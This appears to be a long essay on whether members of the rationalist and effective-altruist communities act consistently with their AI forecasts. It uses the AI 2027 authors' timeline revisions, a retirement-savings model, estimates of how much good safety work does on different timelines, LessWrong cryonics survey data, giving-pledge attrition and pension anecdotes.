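This interference alone ruins the study. Even if the group had become more fervent, nobody could know whether it would have done so without him. Kelly's evidence that belief collapsed afterwards is good but less complete. The group dissolved, and Martin never defends the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings. In 1955 she told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. That abandons the prophecy, but it is also the kind of excuse dissonance theory would predict. Kelly found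 no record that Laughead or his wife ever formally recanted.

AlterNet's *How a key psychological concept was undermined once 'UFOs failed to arrive'* quotes a scholar, Saha, who objects that Kelly is "very dismissive" of members' continuing belief in UFOs. Kelly replies that Festinger and his colleagues were writing about a particular prophecy. They didn't expect followers of a failed Christian prophet to give up Christianity, so Kelly argues that, by their own standard, believing in aliens doesn't count as still believing the prophecy.

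Other studies mostly support Kelly. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group after a failed apocalypse found no burst of recruitment, and a Baha'i group shrank and lost enthusiasm after a failed prediction. Some reviewers have concluded that religious groups usually survive such failures, but Kelly argues that they reached this conclusion partly because surviving groups are easier to find and study.

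The rationalists had relied on the book too. A LessWrong post, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, notes that Yudkowsky cited the book in "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". That essay argues that a group can become more extreme after a failure because its doubters leave. The argument doesn't depend on the book's account of Martin's group, because departures alone can shift a group's average view, as they may have done in the LessWrong census. But Martin's case shows that nearly everyone may leave after a failure.

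### How the authors of *AI 2027* revised their dates

*AI 2027* invites comparison with failed prophecies because it has a year in its title. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, including timelines, then filled in details that were individually unlikely. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was also 2027 when they began the first draft in January 2024.

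AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's medians, with many of the reasons for each change.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 | 4 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median came forward by 29 years and Kokotajlo's by one. In 2021 Lifland discounted early dates because he thought people who go into AI and AI safety tend to expect AGI soon. He moved to 2050 after AI did far better on mathematics and exam questions than he had predicted. He thinks he then moved to 2038 because of GPT-4 and Cotra's revised forecasts. He has forgotten exactly why he moved to 2035 but thinks it was partly "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Later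 moves came from his group's own model and AI's results on research tasks.

Lifland attributes part of the three-year change in his views to the people he spent time with, and most of the rest to events. People are not very good at remembering why they changed their minds, and they may prefer to credit evidence. But few forecasters publish a reason as unflattering as the influence of their peers, and his willingness to do so makes his other reasons somewhat more believable.

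During 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their median dates for AGI later. After a critic found mistakes in their timelines model, they paid the critic $500 and agreed to fix most of the mistakes, but stood by their main conclusion. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. In April 2026, after AI coding had progressed faster than they expected, both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier.

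The median date in a forecast can move later just because time passes, without the forecaster having made an error. Suppose someone thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the ten years from 2026 to 2035. Their median is the end of 2030. If 2026 passes without AGI, nine equally likely years remain, and the median becomes mid-2031. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years during 2025, which is too much for this effect to explain, so he had changed his mind.

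In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) score their own scenario and estimate that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best AI scored 74.5% on a test of software problems by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75%, but they preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power.

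In August 2026 they raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may come from a change in method, because they had dropped several older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also admitted that they had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026. Kokotajlo became a little more confident because three ways of forecasting automated coding gave similar dates. However, the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede in a footnote that they may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

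None of this resembles the story in *When Prophecy Fails*. The authors announced their misses and moved their dates both earlier and later. They have kept campaigning, but like Martin, they were already doing so before any prediction came due. In July 2026 they proposed slowing AI down so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but they were recommending that date, not making a new forecast.

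But they haven't faced as hard a test as Martin did. Her flood had a date, while a median leaves a 50% chance that AGI comes later, so a single year passing without AGI can't prove it wrong. Their broader belief, that AGI will come and could be catastrophic, doesn't depend on 2027. The same is true of the 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and were interviewed for Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly, and they remained committed to their cause. The Berkeley professor Stuart Russell said the case for concern had never been about AGI being imminent, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought the work would be urgent even if AGI were thirty years away. This is reasonable, since a two-year delay hardly affects the need to prepare. But it also makes their commitment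 very little evidence of whether they would recognise a failed forecast.

### Persuasion by arguments and events

Members may agree mainly because the evidence persuaded them. This explanation is strong for timelines, because outsiders' forecasts also changed, which we would not expect if members were only influencing each other. AI researchers in general moved their dates much earlier between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys. Toner describes a similar change across the AI world, from many decades to somewhere between a few years and twenty.

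In 2025, when progress looked slower, the best-known forecasters and most of the journalist's 20 interviewees moved their dates later, which also counts against a purely social explanation. The summary of a podcast interview with Shazeda Ahmed, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency*, describes the field as a community sustained by a "spiral of reproduced urgency". If urgency mostly produced more urgency, the dates should have kept getting earlier.

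Events explain these communities' agreement about p(doom) less well than their agreement about dates. The sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had also seen GPT-4, and they expected about the same AI capabilities by 2100 as the concerned group, but they still thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Better AI is evidence that AGI may be close, but much weaker evidence about whether people could control it. Many members were also worried long before AI was impressive. The early arguments may have convinced them because those arguments are good, but who joined and who stayed explains more of their agreement about doom than of their agreement about dates.

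## How much a forecast should change what a person does

Suppose Maya, a 40-year-old biologist, says in a survey that there is a 50% chance AI will have ended or transformed the economy by the time she retires. Like the engineer in the first section, she still pays into her pension as if AI didn't matter. To judge whether she believes her own number, we need to know how much less she would save if she did.

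### What it means to believe a forecast

In 1974 the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished people's "espoused theory", how they say they would act, from their "theory-in-use", the rules that would explain what they do. Argyris's *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) describes a team of management consultants who said they believed in continuous improvement. Their manager spent about three hours discussing his own mistakes on a project and then asked about theirs. They blamed the clients and the managers. Argyris thought people rarely notice such contradictions and become defensive when someone points them out.

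On this account, Maya has never noticed the conflict and will think of a reason for her pension only when a friend asks. But infed's profile *Chris Argyris* notes that Argyris and his associates did most of the research on the theory themselves. Much of that research also concerns situations in which people risk embarrassment, and filling in a pension form carries no such risk.

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Belief* uses a parable of Carl Sagan's to describe a more suspicious kind of gap. Someone claims to have a dragon in their garage. When visitors ask to see it, the owner says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, the owner says it is silent, and when they suggest throwing flour in the air to reveal its outline, the owner says flour passes through it. Yudkowsky points out that the owner knows in advance which results will need excuses, and so must expect to find an ordinary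 garage. Perhaps the owner only feels that it is good to believe in the dragon, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "belief in belief".

People who merely believe in believing a forecast will avoid risking anything on it. Maya would resemble the dragon's owner if she predicted that AI would transform the economy but explained in advance why the change would never appear in wages, growth or employment. Declining a bet about next year is different, because someone whose forecast has a long tail can honestly expect next year to be ordinary.

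Sometimes what people do differs from what they believe only because of a reflex. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, discusses visitors to a glass walkway high above the floor of the Grand Canyon. They wouldn't step onto it unless they were sure it would hold, but some cling to the sides. Gendler calls the automatic state behind this reaction an "alief". If asked to bet, the visitors would bet that the glass would hold. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases.

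Alief could explain why Maya feels calm when she reads about AI, or panics at a headline she knows is silly. It might also explain a monthly payment she set up at 25 and has continued out of habit. It can't explain a contribution she chose last month after thinking about it for a week, because Gendler expects considered choices to follow belief.

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel treats belief as a cluster of tendencies to say, feel and do certain things, and a person can have some without the others. One of the paper's examples is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white student does. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent,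 or that she doesn't, just as there is no simple answer to whether a man of five foot eleven is tall.

If Maya is in between in this way, the best description of her depends on why we want one. Someone choosing speakers for a debate can rely on what she says, but someone who wants to know whether she would vote to spend a charity's endowment by 2035 should look at her other large decisions. Schwitzgebel adds that a single number often describes a person's confidence poorly, which is awkward for communities that constantly exchange such numbers.

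Other philosophers explain these conflicts differently. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom suggests that people's confidence may change with context, so Maya might be 50% confident at a conference and 10% confident at the bank. *Dissonance and Irrationality* (2014) argues that people like Juliet have two contradictory beliefs. Researchers could test Rowbottom's idea by asking people to estimate the same probability at a conference and on the day they choose their pension contributions.

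*Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* (Van Leeuwen, 2014) argues that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes. A factual belief guides people in every setting, supports their other reasoning and tends to disappear when the evidence goes against it. A religious credence is active mainly in religious settings, feels like something one ought to hold, and depends on the authority of special people. One of its examples is the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as present and powerful when they build tombs or interpret dreams, but in other contexts treat death as the complete end of a person.

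If forecasts about AI worked like religious credences, community members would use them at meetups and in grant applications but ignore them when managing their own money. They would also abandon them more readily when an admired leader was disgraced than when AI progress was slower than forecast. *AI 2027* doesn't fit this description, since its writers moved their dates both earlier and later as results came in, but they are professional forecasters and may not be typical.

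Philosophers also dispute the distinction. Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, objects that ordinary factual beliefs depend on context too, and that supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour across contexts. Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, rejects Levy's explanation of why beliefs shift. *Religion as Make-Believe*, a review of Van Leeuwen's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that the book offers no systematic evidence of how many religious people hold each attitude. If Levy is right, Maya's forecast could be an ordinary factual belief even if she forgets it at the bank.

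### How much to save

Before we apply any of these accounts to Maya's pension, we need to know what someone who fully believed her forecast would do. Suppose her adult life is split equally between work and retirement. She earns all her income while working, and her savings earn no interest. The chance that her savings will be useful to her in retirement is *q*. Otherwise, she will be dead or everyone will be rich. She has log utility, which means an extra dollar is worth half as much to her when she has twice as much to spend.

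If she saves a share *s* of her income, the part of her expected utility that depends on saving is

ln(1 − *s*) + *q* ln(*s*)

Saving slightly more lowers her utility while she is working by 1/(1 − *s*) for each extra unit saved, and raises her expected utility in retirement by *q*/*s*. The loss and gain are equal at the best savings rate, so *s* = *q*/(1 + *q*). She should save half of her income if she is certain to need the money, and a third if the chance is 50%.

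Denkenberger's *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes a simpler rule for effective altruists, which is to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before they retire and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. Someone who gives this a 50% chance would save half the normal amount.

| Chance that savings are usable | Log utility | Denkenberger's rule |
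|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 43% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |

The best savings rate in the model is higher than the rule's because Maya's retirement would be very uncomfortable if she had saved little and needed the money. Denkenberger also says that fuller calculations give a somewhat higher rate than the rule. The rule is closer to the model's best rate when retirement is short compared with working life. For someone who works for 40 years and is retired for 20, the best rate falls from 33% to 20% when *q* falls to 50%, while the rule gives 17%.

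Maya's *q* may be higher than the chance that AI hasn't arrived by the time she retires, because she might need savings even if it has. Denkenberger notes that AI could transform the economy without governments providing an income that satisfies people. If Maya gives a 50% chance that AI arrives before she retires, and thinks she would still need savings in a fifth of those futures, her *q* is 60% and she should save 37.5%. If she expects AI to take her job soon but expects money to remain useful, she may have reason to save more than her colleagues.

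The model also treats pessimists and optimists alike. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction before retirement and someone who sees a 50% chance of universal wealth both have a *q* of 50%, so a small pension doesn't show that its owner expects a catastrophe.

### What a saving rate reveals

It is tempting to run the model backwards and work out Maya's *q* from her savings. But people differ in how much they mind being poor. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for log utility. At 3, doubling a person's spending divides the value of an extra dollar by eight instead of two. The best saving rate is then

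*s* = *q*^(1/3) / (1 + *q*^(1/3))

With a *q* of 50%, Maya would save 44%. An observer who wrongly assumed she had log utility would infer from this that her *q* was 79%. If her risk aversion were 10, she would save 48%, almost the same as someone who ignored AI altogether.

People also differ in how much they care about their future selves. A commenter on Denkenberger's post argued that a person is only a chain of psychological connections, so the more distant your retirement is, the more saving for it is like saving for somebody else's. Someone with log utility who gives their older self half the weight of their present self would save a third of their income even without taking AI into account. Someone who gives both selves equal weight would save the same share with a *q* of 50%, or with a *q* of only 12.5% if their risk aversion is 3.

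Schwitzgebel discusses a similar problem, using an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A skater who believes the ice is thin will usually warn others. But a skater who would enjoy watching them fall through may say nothing, and that silence is no evidence that the skater thinks the ice is safe. So we can't infer what people believe from what they do without assuming something about what they want.

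A change in Maya's saving would be more informative than its level, because comparing her with her earlier self removes much of the effect of her tastes. If her *q* fell from 75% to 50%, her saving should fall by ten percentage points if her risk aversion is 1, but by only about three if it is 3, and a rise in her rent could easily hide the smaller fall. Her friends would learn more by asking what she thinks money will be worth in each future.

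### Why effort doesn't follow the size of the risk

When Maya plans her retirement, nearly all she needs from her forecast is the chance that her savings will be useful, because she can't do much to change it. But someone deciding whether to work on AI safety for the sake of others needs to know how much their work would lower the risk. A person who puts p(doom) at 2% and has an idea that could halve it has a much stronger reason to change career than someone who puts it at 50% and can't think of anything useful to do.

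A very high risk can also make effort less valuable. For example, a project that would raise the chance of survival by a tenth of its current level adds less when that chance is low.

| Current p(doom) | Chance of survival before | Chance of survival after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 |

The project does about 25 times as much good at a p(doom) of 50% as at either extreme. If all projects worked like this, someone almost sure of doom and someone almost sure of survival would have about equally strong reasons to work on AI safety. Real projects may work differently, but the example shows why nobody can infer a person's p(doom) from their job.

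A forecast can therefore affect a person's saving and effort differently. An accountant who expects doom but sees no way to help might reasonably cut pension contributions and stay an accountant. A safety researcher with a p(doom) of 3% might reasonably keep a full pension. Denkenberger suggests that effective altruists donate much of what they don't save, so the accountant should check whether a donation would help before concluding that nothing would.

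### Whether to plan for short timelines

People who work on AI safety have to decide which arrival dates for advanced AI to prepare for. Some argue for concentrating on very short timelines, even if they are fairly unlikely, because few others would have had time to prepare and the danger would be greater. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor separate the probability of each scenario from its leverage, meaning how much good a strategy would do if that scenario happened.

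The leverage of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated this value, on a scale where 1 is a nearly ideal future, for scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They multiplied guesses about whether humanity would avoid other disasters, such as a group of fewer than 20 people seizing nearly all the world's resources, and whether those in charge would have good values.

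| AI research automated by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rate the 2035 scenario highest. In the 2027 scenario, they worry that AI would improve so fast that a few people could seize power. In the 2045 scenario, they think China is more likely to lead, which they expect to make extreme concentration of power more likely. If the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, someone should prefer to prepare for 2027 only if they could reduce the takeover risk by at least 29% more in that scenario than in 2035 by Taylor's figures, or at least 54% more by MacAskill's.

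The estimates are very rough. Taylor's are three to five times MacAskill's, and the two admit that on another day they could easily have ranked the short scenario first. The method is more useful than the numbers. Suppose a researcher could lower the takeover risk by two percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by one point in the 2035 scenario. Using Taylor's values, leverage is 0.42 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035. But if the researcher thinks the 2035 scenario is three times as likely, preparing for it does almost twice as much expected good as preparing for 2027.

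The best date to plan for also depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought suggests that experienced researchers who can start immediately should focus on short timelines. It suggests that funders should plan for a date closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend effectively by the end of 2027. It also suggests that people trying to improve the future in other ways, for example by protecting public debate, should tentatively plan for 2045, because their work matters only if humanity avoids a takeover, which is more likely on that timeline.

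Delaney's *What timelines to act on* explains how two people with the same timeline but different p(doom) can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose both see a 20% chance that AGI arrives early and an 80% chance that it arrives late. The optimist puts the chance of disaster at 20% if AGI arrives early and 1% if it arrives late. More than 80% of the optimist's p(doom) comes from early arrival, so that is the danger to work on. The pessimist puts the same chances at 99.9% and 90%. Nearly all the pessimist's chance of avoiding disaster comes from late arrival, so it may make sense to prepare for that.

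Delaney tentatively favours planning for a date at the 30th percentile of one's distribution. Carla's imaginary forecast in the first section had a median of 2035, and its 30th percentile is about 2031. One reason to plan for an early date is that people who do so can change their plans if AI takes longer, while people who plan for a late date may have no time to switch. But Delaney thinks people at leading AI companies should concentrate on earlier dates than school students should, even when they share a forecast. A student who starts a long degree and an engineer who gives up everything else to work on safety may therefore have the same forecast for AGI.

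Long projects can be worthwhile even for people with short timelines. Ana, another of the imaginary forecasters, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2031. If she thinks AGI would make a book due out in 2031 useless, the book keeps 75% of its expected value. It is then worth choosing over an immediate project if, without AGI, it would do at least a third more good. A project that finishes in 2036 would have to do four times as much good as the immediate one. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that unfinished research can also be valuable, because people could direct a later AI to continue it.

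### Telling a reasonable gap from an inconsistent one

A person's conduct may differ from what others expect of their forecast without contradicting it. These tests help to tell the difference:

- Would the forecast change this decision at all? Moving from a p(doom) of 5% to 50% needn't affect whether someone insures their house this year. It should usually affect whether they lock money away for 30 years.
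- Is the gap about the right size? Someone with a *q* of 50% who saves two-thirds of the normal amount is doing what the simple model recommends. If the same person saves more than their colleagues, they need a further reason, such as the fear of losing their job.
- Does the explanation fit the person's other choices? "I can't reduce the risk" is a reason not to change career, but it doesn't justify a pension that assumes the risk is zero.
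- Does the person use the same forecast when it costs them something? It is inconsistent to tell donors that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 and then reject a five-year plan to wind up one's own organisation because 2060 is more realistic, unless the donors know that the first date was only an independent impression.
- Could the person say in advance what would make them act differently? A new excuse each time the evidence changes is a bad sign.
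- Have they had a fair chance to act? Someone who revised a forecast last week may not have reached the paperwork. Someone who has held the same forecast for ten years, and agrees that it calls for a different pension, has run out of that excuse.

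## Personal choices: cryonics, giving pledges, pensions and children

Such tests are easiest to apply when people report what they believe and what they have done about it in the same survey. Respondents to the LessWrong census do this for cryonics, the practice of freezing people when they die in the hope of eventually reviving them. They say how likely they think cryonics is to work and whether they have signed up.

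### Cryonics and taking ideas seriously

In 2014 Scott Alexander used the census to answer a common jibe that rationalists must be gullible because they sign up for cryonics far more often than other people do, even though it probably won't work. He compared newcomers, who had joined within the past six months and had no karma, with experienced members, who had been around for more than two years and had over 1,000 karma.

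| | Newcomers | Experienced members |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 93 | 134 |
| Average time in the community | 1.3 months | 4.5 years |
| Average chance given to revival | 21% | 15% |
| Had signed up | 0% | 13% |
| Didn't want to sign up | 48% | 25% |

Experienced members were slightly more sceptical about cryonics but far more likely to have signed up. They gave it a 15% chance of working, compared with 21% among less experienced members. That difference was only marginally significant, but Alexander had seen the same pattern a year earlier, when the estimates were 12% and 15%.

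Alexander's explanation was that experienced members had learned to take ideas seriously. He imagined a lottery with a $1 million jackpot in which an incompetent official sells only ten tickets, at $1 each. One man calculates that a ticket would earn him $99,999 on average, finds this curious, and walks away because he believes only fools play lotteries. Another makes the same calculation and buys all ten tickets.

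People who are more doubtful than others about cryonics can also be keener to sign up without contradicting themselves. Suppose signing up costs $40,000 over a lifetime. At a 21% chance of revival, it is worth the money to anyone who values revival at more than about $190,000. At 15%, the threshold is about $267,000. Most people who want a second life would probably value it at more than either figure, so the six-point difference should rarely change their decision.

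But Alexander's comparison doesn't show that LessWrong taught anyone to act on their beliefs, and a note among the comments says that he no longer endorses the post. Commenters pointed out that newcomers are probably younger, with less money and less reason to think about dying. The newcomers had also been in the community for under six weeks on average, which is hardly long enough to choose a cryonics provider and arrange the life insurance that often pays for it. People who are drawn to strange ideas may be more likely to stay on the site, in which case they already had the habit when they joined. Or members may sign up because their friends have, especially in the Bay Area. One commenter suggested that experienced members and newcomers were both copying the people around them, but were surrounded by different people.

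Among the experienced members, those more inclined to sign up also thought cryonics more likely to work, a difference that the averages obscure. Those who had signed up gave revival a 26% chance on average, while the rest gave it 12%. Among users with at least 1,000 karma, the median was 1% for those who didn't want to sign up, 5% for those still considering it and 25% for those who wanted to but hadn't. Alexander is still partly right, because even the people who had signed up thought, on average, that it would probably fail.

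*LessWrong and cryonics* pools 3,920 responses from the five censuses between 2009 and 2014. The correlation between people's estimates and how close they were to signing up was 0.27, so the estimates account for only about 7.5% of the variation in attitudes. Karma had almost no correlation with either. The analysis includes code for testing whether experience makes people sign up regardless of their estimates, but no results.

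### Wanting to sign up and not doing it

*Cryonics p(success) estimates are only weakly associated with interest in pursuing cryonics* repeats the comparison with the 2023 census. The table adds the share of respondents who gave each answer in 2024.

| Attitude to signing up | Median chance of success, 2023 | Share of respondents, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 17.5% | 5% |
| Would like to but haven't got around to it | 30% | 19.5% |
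| Still considering it | 10% | 36% |
| Don't want to | 5% | 30% |

About 5% had signed up in 2023 as well. These figures can't be compared with the 13% in Alexander's analysis, which covered only experienced members.

The most optimistic people are those who say they want to sign up but haven't, a habit that members call "cryocrastination". In 2024 there were 51 of them, along with another 15 who said that cryonics wasn't available where they lived, compared with 13 who had signed up. The delay doesn't prove that the 51 disbelieve their own estimates, because people put off paperwork even when nobody doubts what they believe. A commenter on Alexander's post who used to sell and repair computers begged customers to back up their files. The customers knew that hard drives can fail and agreed to do it, but they later came back with a dead drive and no backup.

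Age could explain why people who have signed up for cryonics are less optimistic about it than those who would like to. Younger people have less money and less need to hurry, so they may put off signing up. They can also expect cryonics to have improved by the time they die, so their higher estimates may be about a better procedure. People who have signed up have presumably also had to read about the details, which might have lowered their estimates. The difference could also be chance, since each census includes so few people who have signed up.

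A person's estimate matters less if they don't want to be revived. Some people fear waking up in a terrible future, for example as a computer copy of their mind, forced to work. Respondents also have to assume that no global catastrophe destroys civilisation first. Someone who gives cryonics a 17.5% chance on that assumption, and sees a 35% chance of such a catastrophe, gives it about an 11% chance overall.

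Members disagree about how AI affects the case for cryonics, so the same belief about AI could lead one person to sign up and another to cancel. In *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a LessWrong thread from 2022, one person saw no point in signing up because they expected everyone to be dead soon. Another had become less concerned about signing up their parents, who were in their late fifties. A third thought there was a decent argument that cryonics now mattered more. They didn't give the argument, but a superhuman AI that didn't kill everyone might be able to revive people much sooner than human scientists could.

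### The pledge to give a tenth of one's income

A pledge is easier to check than a belief because it states what the person will do. *GWWC's 2026 strategy* (Giving What We Can, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 people have pledged at least a tenth of their income to the organisations they think can do the most good with it, including about 1,100 who pledged in 2025.

Respondents to the EA Survey used to report how much they earned and gave. Among pledgers who weren't students and earned more than $10,000 a year, 62% gave at least a tenth of their income in 2015, 54% in 2016 and 52% in 2017. Some people give two years' donations at once, which makes them look as if they broke the pledge in the other year. Averaging 2015 and 2016 raises the share to 69%, so the timing of donations explains part of the shortfall but not most of it.

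Some respondents might have been wrong about having taken the pledge, so the analysts checked the names they gave against the official list of members. Of 59 people who appeared to have missed the target in 2017, 48 were on the list. Income was the best predictor of who kept the pledge. People earning more than $100,000 were far more likely to keep it than those earning under $30,000.

Rethink Priorities found that the median pledger in the 2018 survey had given 7.22% of their income, but this included students, whom the pledge asked for only 1% of their spending money. Without students, the median was 10%, compared with 2.2% for people who hadn't pledged. Pledgers who missed the target still gave 4.5% of their income on average, compared with 2.4% for non-pledgers who gave less than a tenth. Pledging probably makes some people more generous, but people who are already generous are also more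 likely to pledge.

Most effective altruists have not made such a pledge. Rethink Priorities' *Donations* reports that respondents to the 2020 survey gave a median of 2.14% of their income in 2019, and about a fifth gave 10% or more. Later surveys have not included a question about amounts. Even people who said they were "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, gave a median of only 4.58%, or about $2,000. Many of them were new to the movement and may not have had the well-paid job yet. Those earning to give who had joined between 2009 and 2014 gave about 20%.

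### Pledgers who stop answering

The EA Survey probably makes pledgers look more reliable than they are, because people who have drifted away from the movement seldom fill it in. Giving What We Can lists everyone who took the pledge, including those who left, and has a website where they can record donations. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to ten years of these records. About 59% of pledgers record a donation in their first year, 44% in their second and 36% in their third, and the share eventually levels off at around 28%. Those who keep recording donations give about $8,500 a year, and this amount stays fairly steady.

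Pledgers can keep the promise without reporting their donations, though. *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* uses figures from an earlier evaluation to chart how many people from each year's intake were still reporting. Several commenters said that they gave but didn't report it, and one had barely reported anything in ten years of keeping the pledge. These commenters still read posts about Giving What We Can, so they are a poor guide to everyone who has stopped reporting.

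About 65% of those who had pledged before 2023 recorded no donations that year, and Whitfield tried to find out whether they were giving. Giving What We Can surveyed a sample of them, but only about a tenth replied. Of the 48 who replied, 28 said they had given to highly effective charities. If the respondents were typical, pledgers had given almost $25 million in 2023 that Giving What We Can had no record of, which Whitfield found implausible.

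Giving What We Can then chose 50 of the people who hadn't replied, emailed them again and found 25 of them on LinkedIn. Six reported how much they had given to highly effective charities that year, and in each case the amount was zero. Two more said they had given but didn't provide a figure, and Whitfield left them out.

The overall estimate depends almost entirely on what one assumes about people who ignored the first survey.

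| Assumption about those who didn't reply | Pledgers who gave in 2023 |
|---|---|
| None of them gave | 39% |
| A quarter gave, like two of the eight in the follow-up | 53% |
| They gave as often as those who replied | 73% |

Whitfield thinks the truth is close to the first row. People who have kept a promise are usually happy to say so, and those who haven't may prefer not to answer. The evaluation later gives the share who may not be giving as 40%, but by Whitfield's own calculation it is about 60%. I would guess that between 40% and 55% gave something that year. Some of them will have given less than a tenth of their income. But several people in the follow-up said they had no income, so their pledge didn't require them to give anything. Others meant to start giving again later.

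Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that pledgers drop out faster than the previous evaluation estimated, although those who stay give more over time.

Perhaps half of the people who take the pledge give nothing to highly effective charities in a typical year, even though they chose the commitment themselves and know exactly what it requires. People who report a high p(doom) in a survey have promised nothing about their pensions, and it is much less clear how they should respond to the forecast. If many of them keep saving as before, they are no more inconsistent than people who take the pledge.

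### Pensions

The evidence about pensions consists of interviews, forum threads and second-hand stories. These show what some people do and how they explain it, but not how common the behaviour is, because journalists look for striking cases and people who haven't changed anything have little reason to write about it.

The best-known examples come from *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic. Nate Soares of MIRI told Wong that he doesn't put money into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, because he doesn't expect the world to still be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could use the money, if there are still people at all.

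Both men's choices fit their stated beliefs, but they are also public campaigners, and press reports of large pensions could embarrass them. They therefore have more reason than most members to make their finances match their forecasts. Someone with an empty 401(k) may also have savings elsewhere. One person in the 2022 thread had cut their 401(k) contributions because they couldn't touch the money for almost four decades, but had put more into investments they could use sooner.

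A story from London suggests that a whole office made the same choice. At a party in the summer of 2022, an AI alignment researcher told a member of the local effective altruism community that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into their pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The member published the conversation much later and warned that the stories in the post relied on a "so so" memory. Even if the researcher was right about his colleagues' contributions, he may not have known all their reasons, since many British workers who never think about AI also contribute only the minimum.

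The same person hosted an event on AI governance in June 2023 and asked the audience of about 70 to stick notes on a chart showing when they expected AGI and how likely they thought it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest cluster was at about 20 years and a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the second largest was at about seven years and a 75% chance. The host did not ask whether people in the second group were paying less into their pensions than those in the first.

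Several readers of that post replied that they were still saving. One pointed out that money in an American retirement account can be easier to reach than people assume. With a Roth account, people pay tax on the money before it goes in, and can often withdraw their own contributions early without paying more. Creditors usually can't take retirement savings if the owner goes bankrupt, and many means-tested benefits ignore them. Another member argued that a Roth account beats an ordinary taxable one even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030, because the tax on the way in is the same and the growth is tax-free. These members' contributions are therefore very weak evidence of when they expect AGI, though paying into a pension that stays locked for 30 years would be stronger evidence.

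Others save in case AI is slow or disappointing. A young doctor in India wrote in the 2022 thread that money wouldn't matter if AGI came quickly, because it would either fix everything or kill everyone. The doctor was saving for the less likely case in which AI puts people out of work for years before AGI arrives. Someone who gave a 94% chance of things turning out all right kept a broad index fund in case humanity survived but governments didn't hand out money. Another had considered giving up a plan to retire early, but found that savings made them less anxious.

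In early 2024, just after Google announced Gemini 1.5, an AI model that could take in very long documents, and OpenAI announced Sora, which generated video, an Australian who regretted paying into a pension explained what had changed. The Australian's median date for AGI had moved only a little, but the late tail of the forecast had become much shorter. The late tail is the right part of a forecast to use when planning for retirement. Ana and Ben, the imaginary forecasters in the first section, have medians of 2033 and 2034. If both retire in 2060, Ben still sees a one-in-four chance that AGI won't have arrived, while Ana sees a chance below one in ten. Ben has good reason to keep paying into a pension, even though someone who knew only their medians would expect the two to save about the same.

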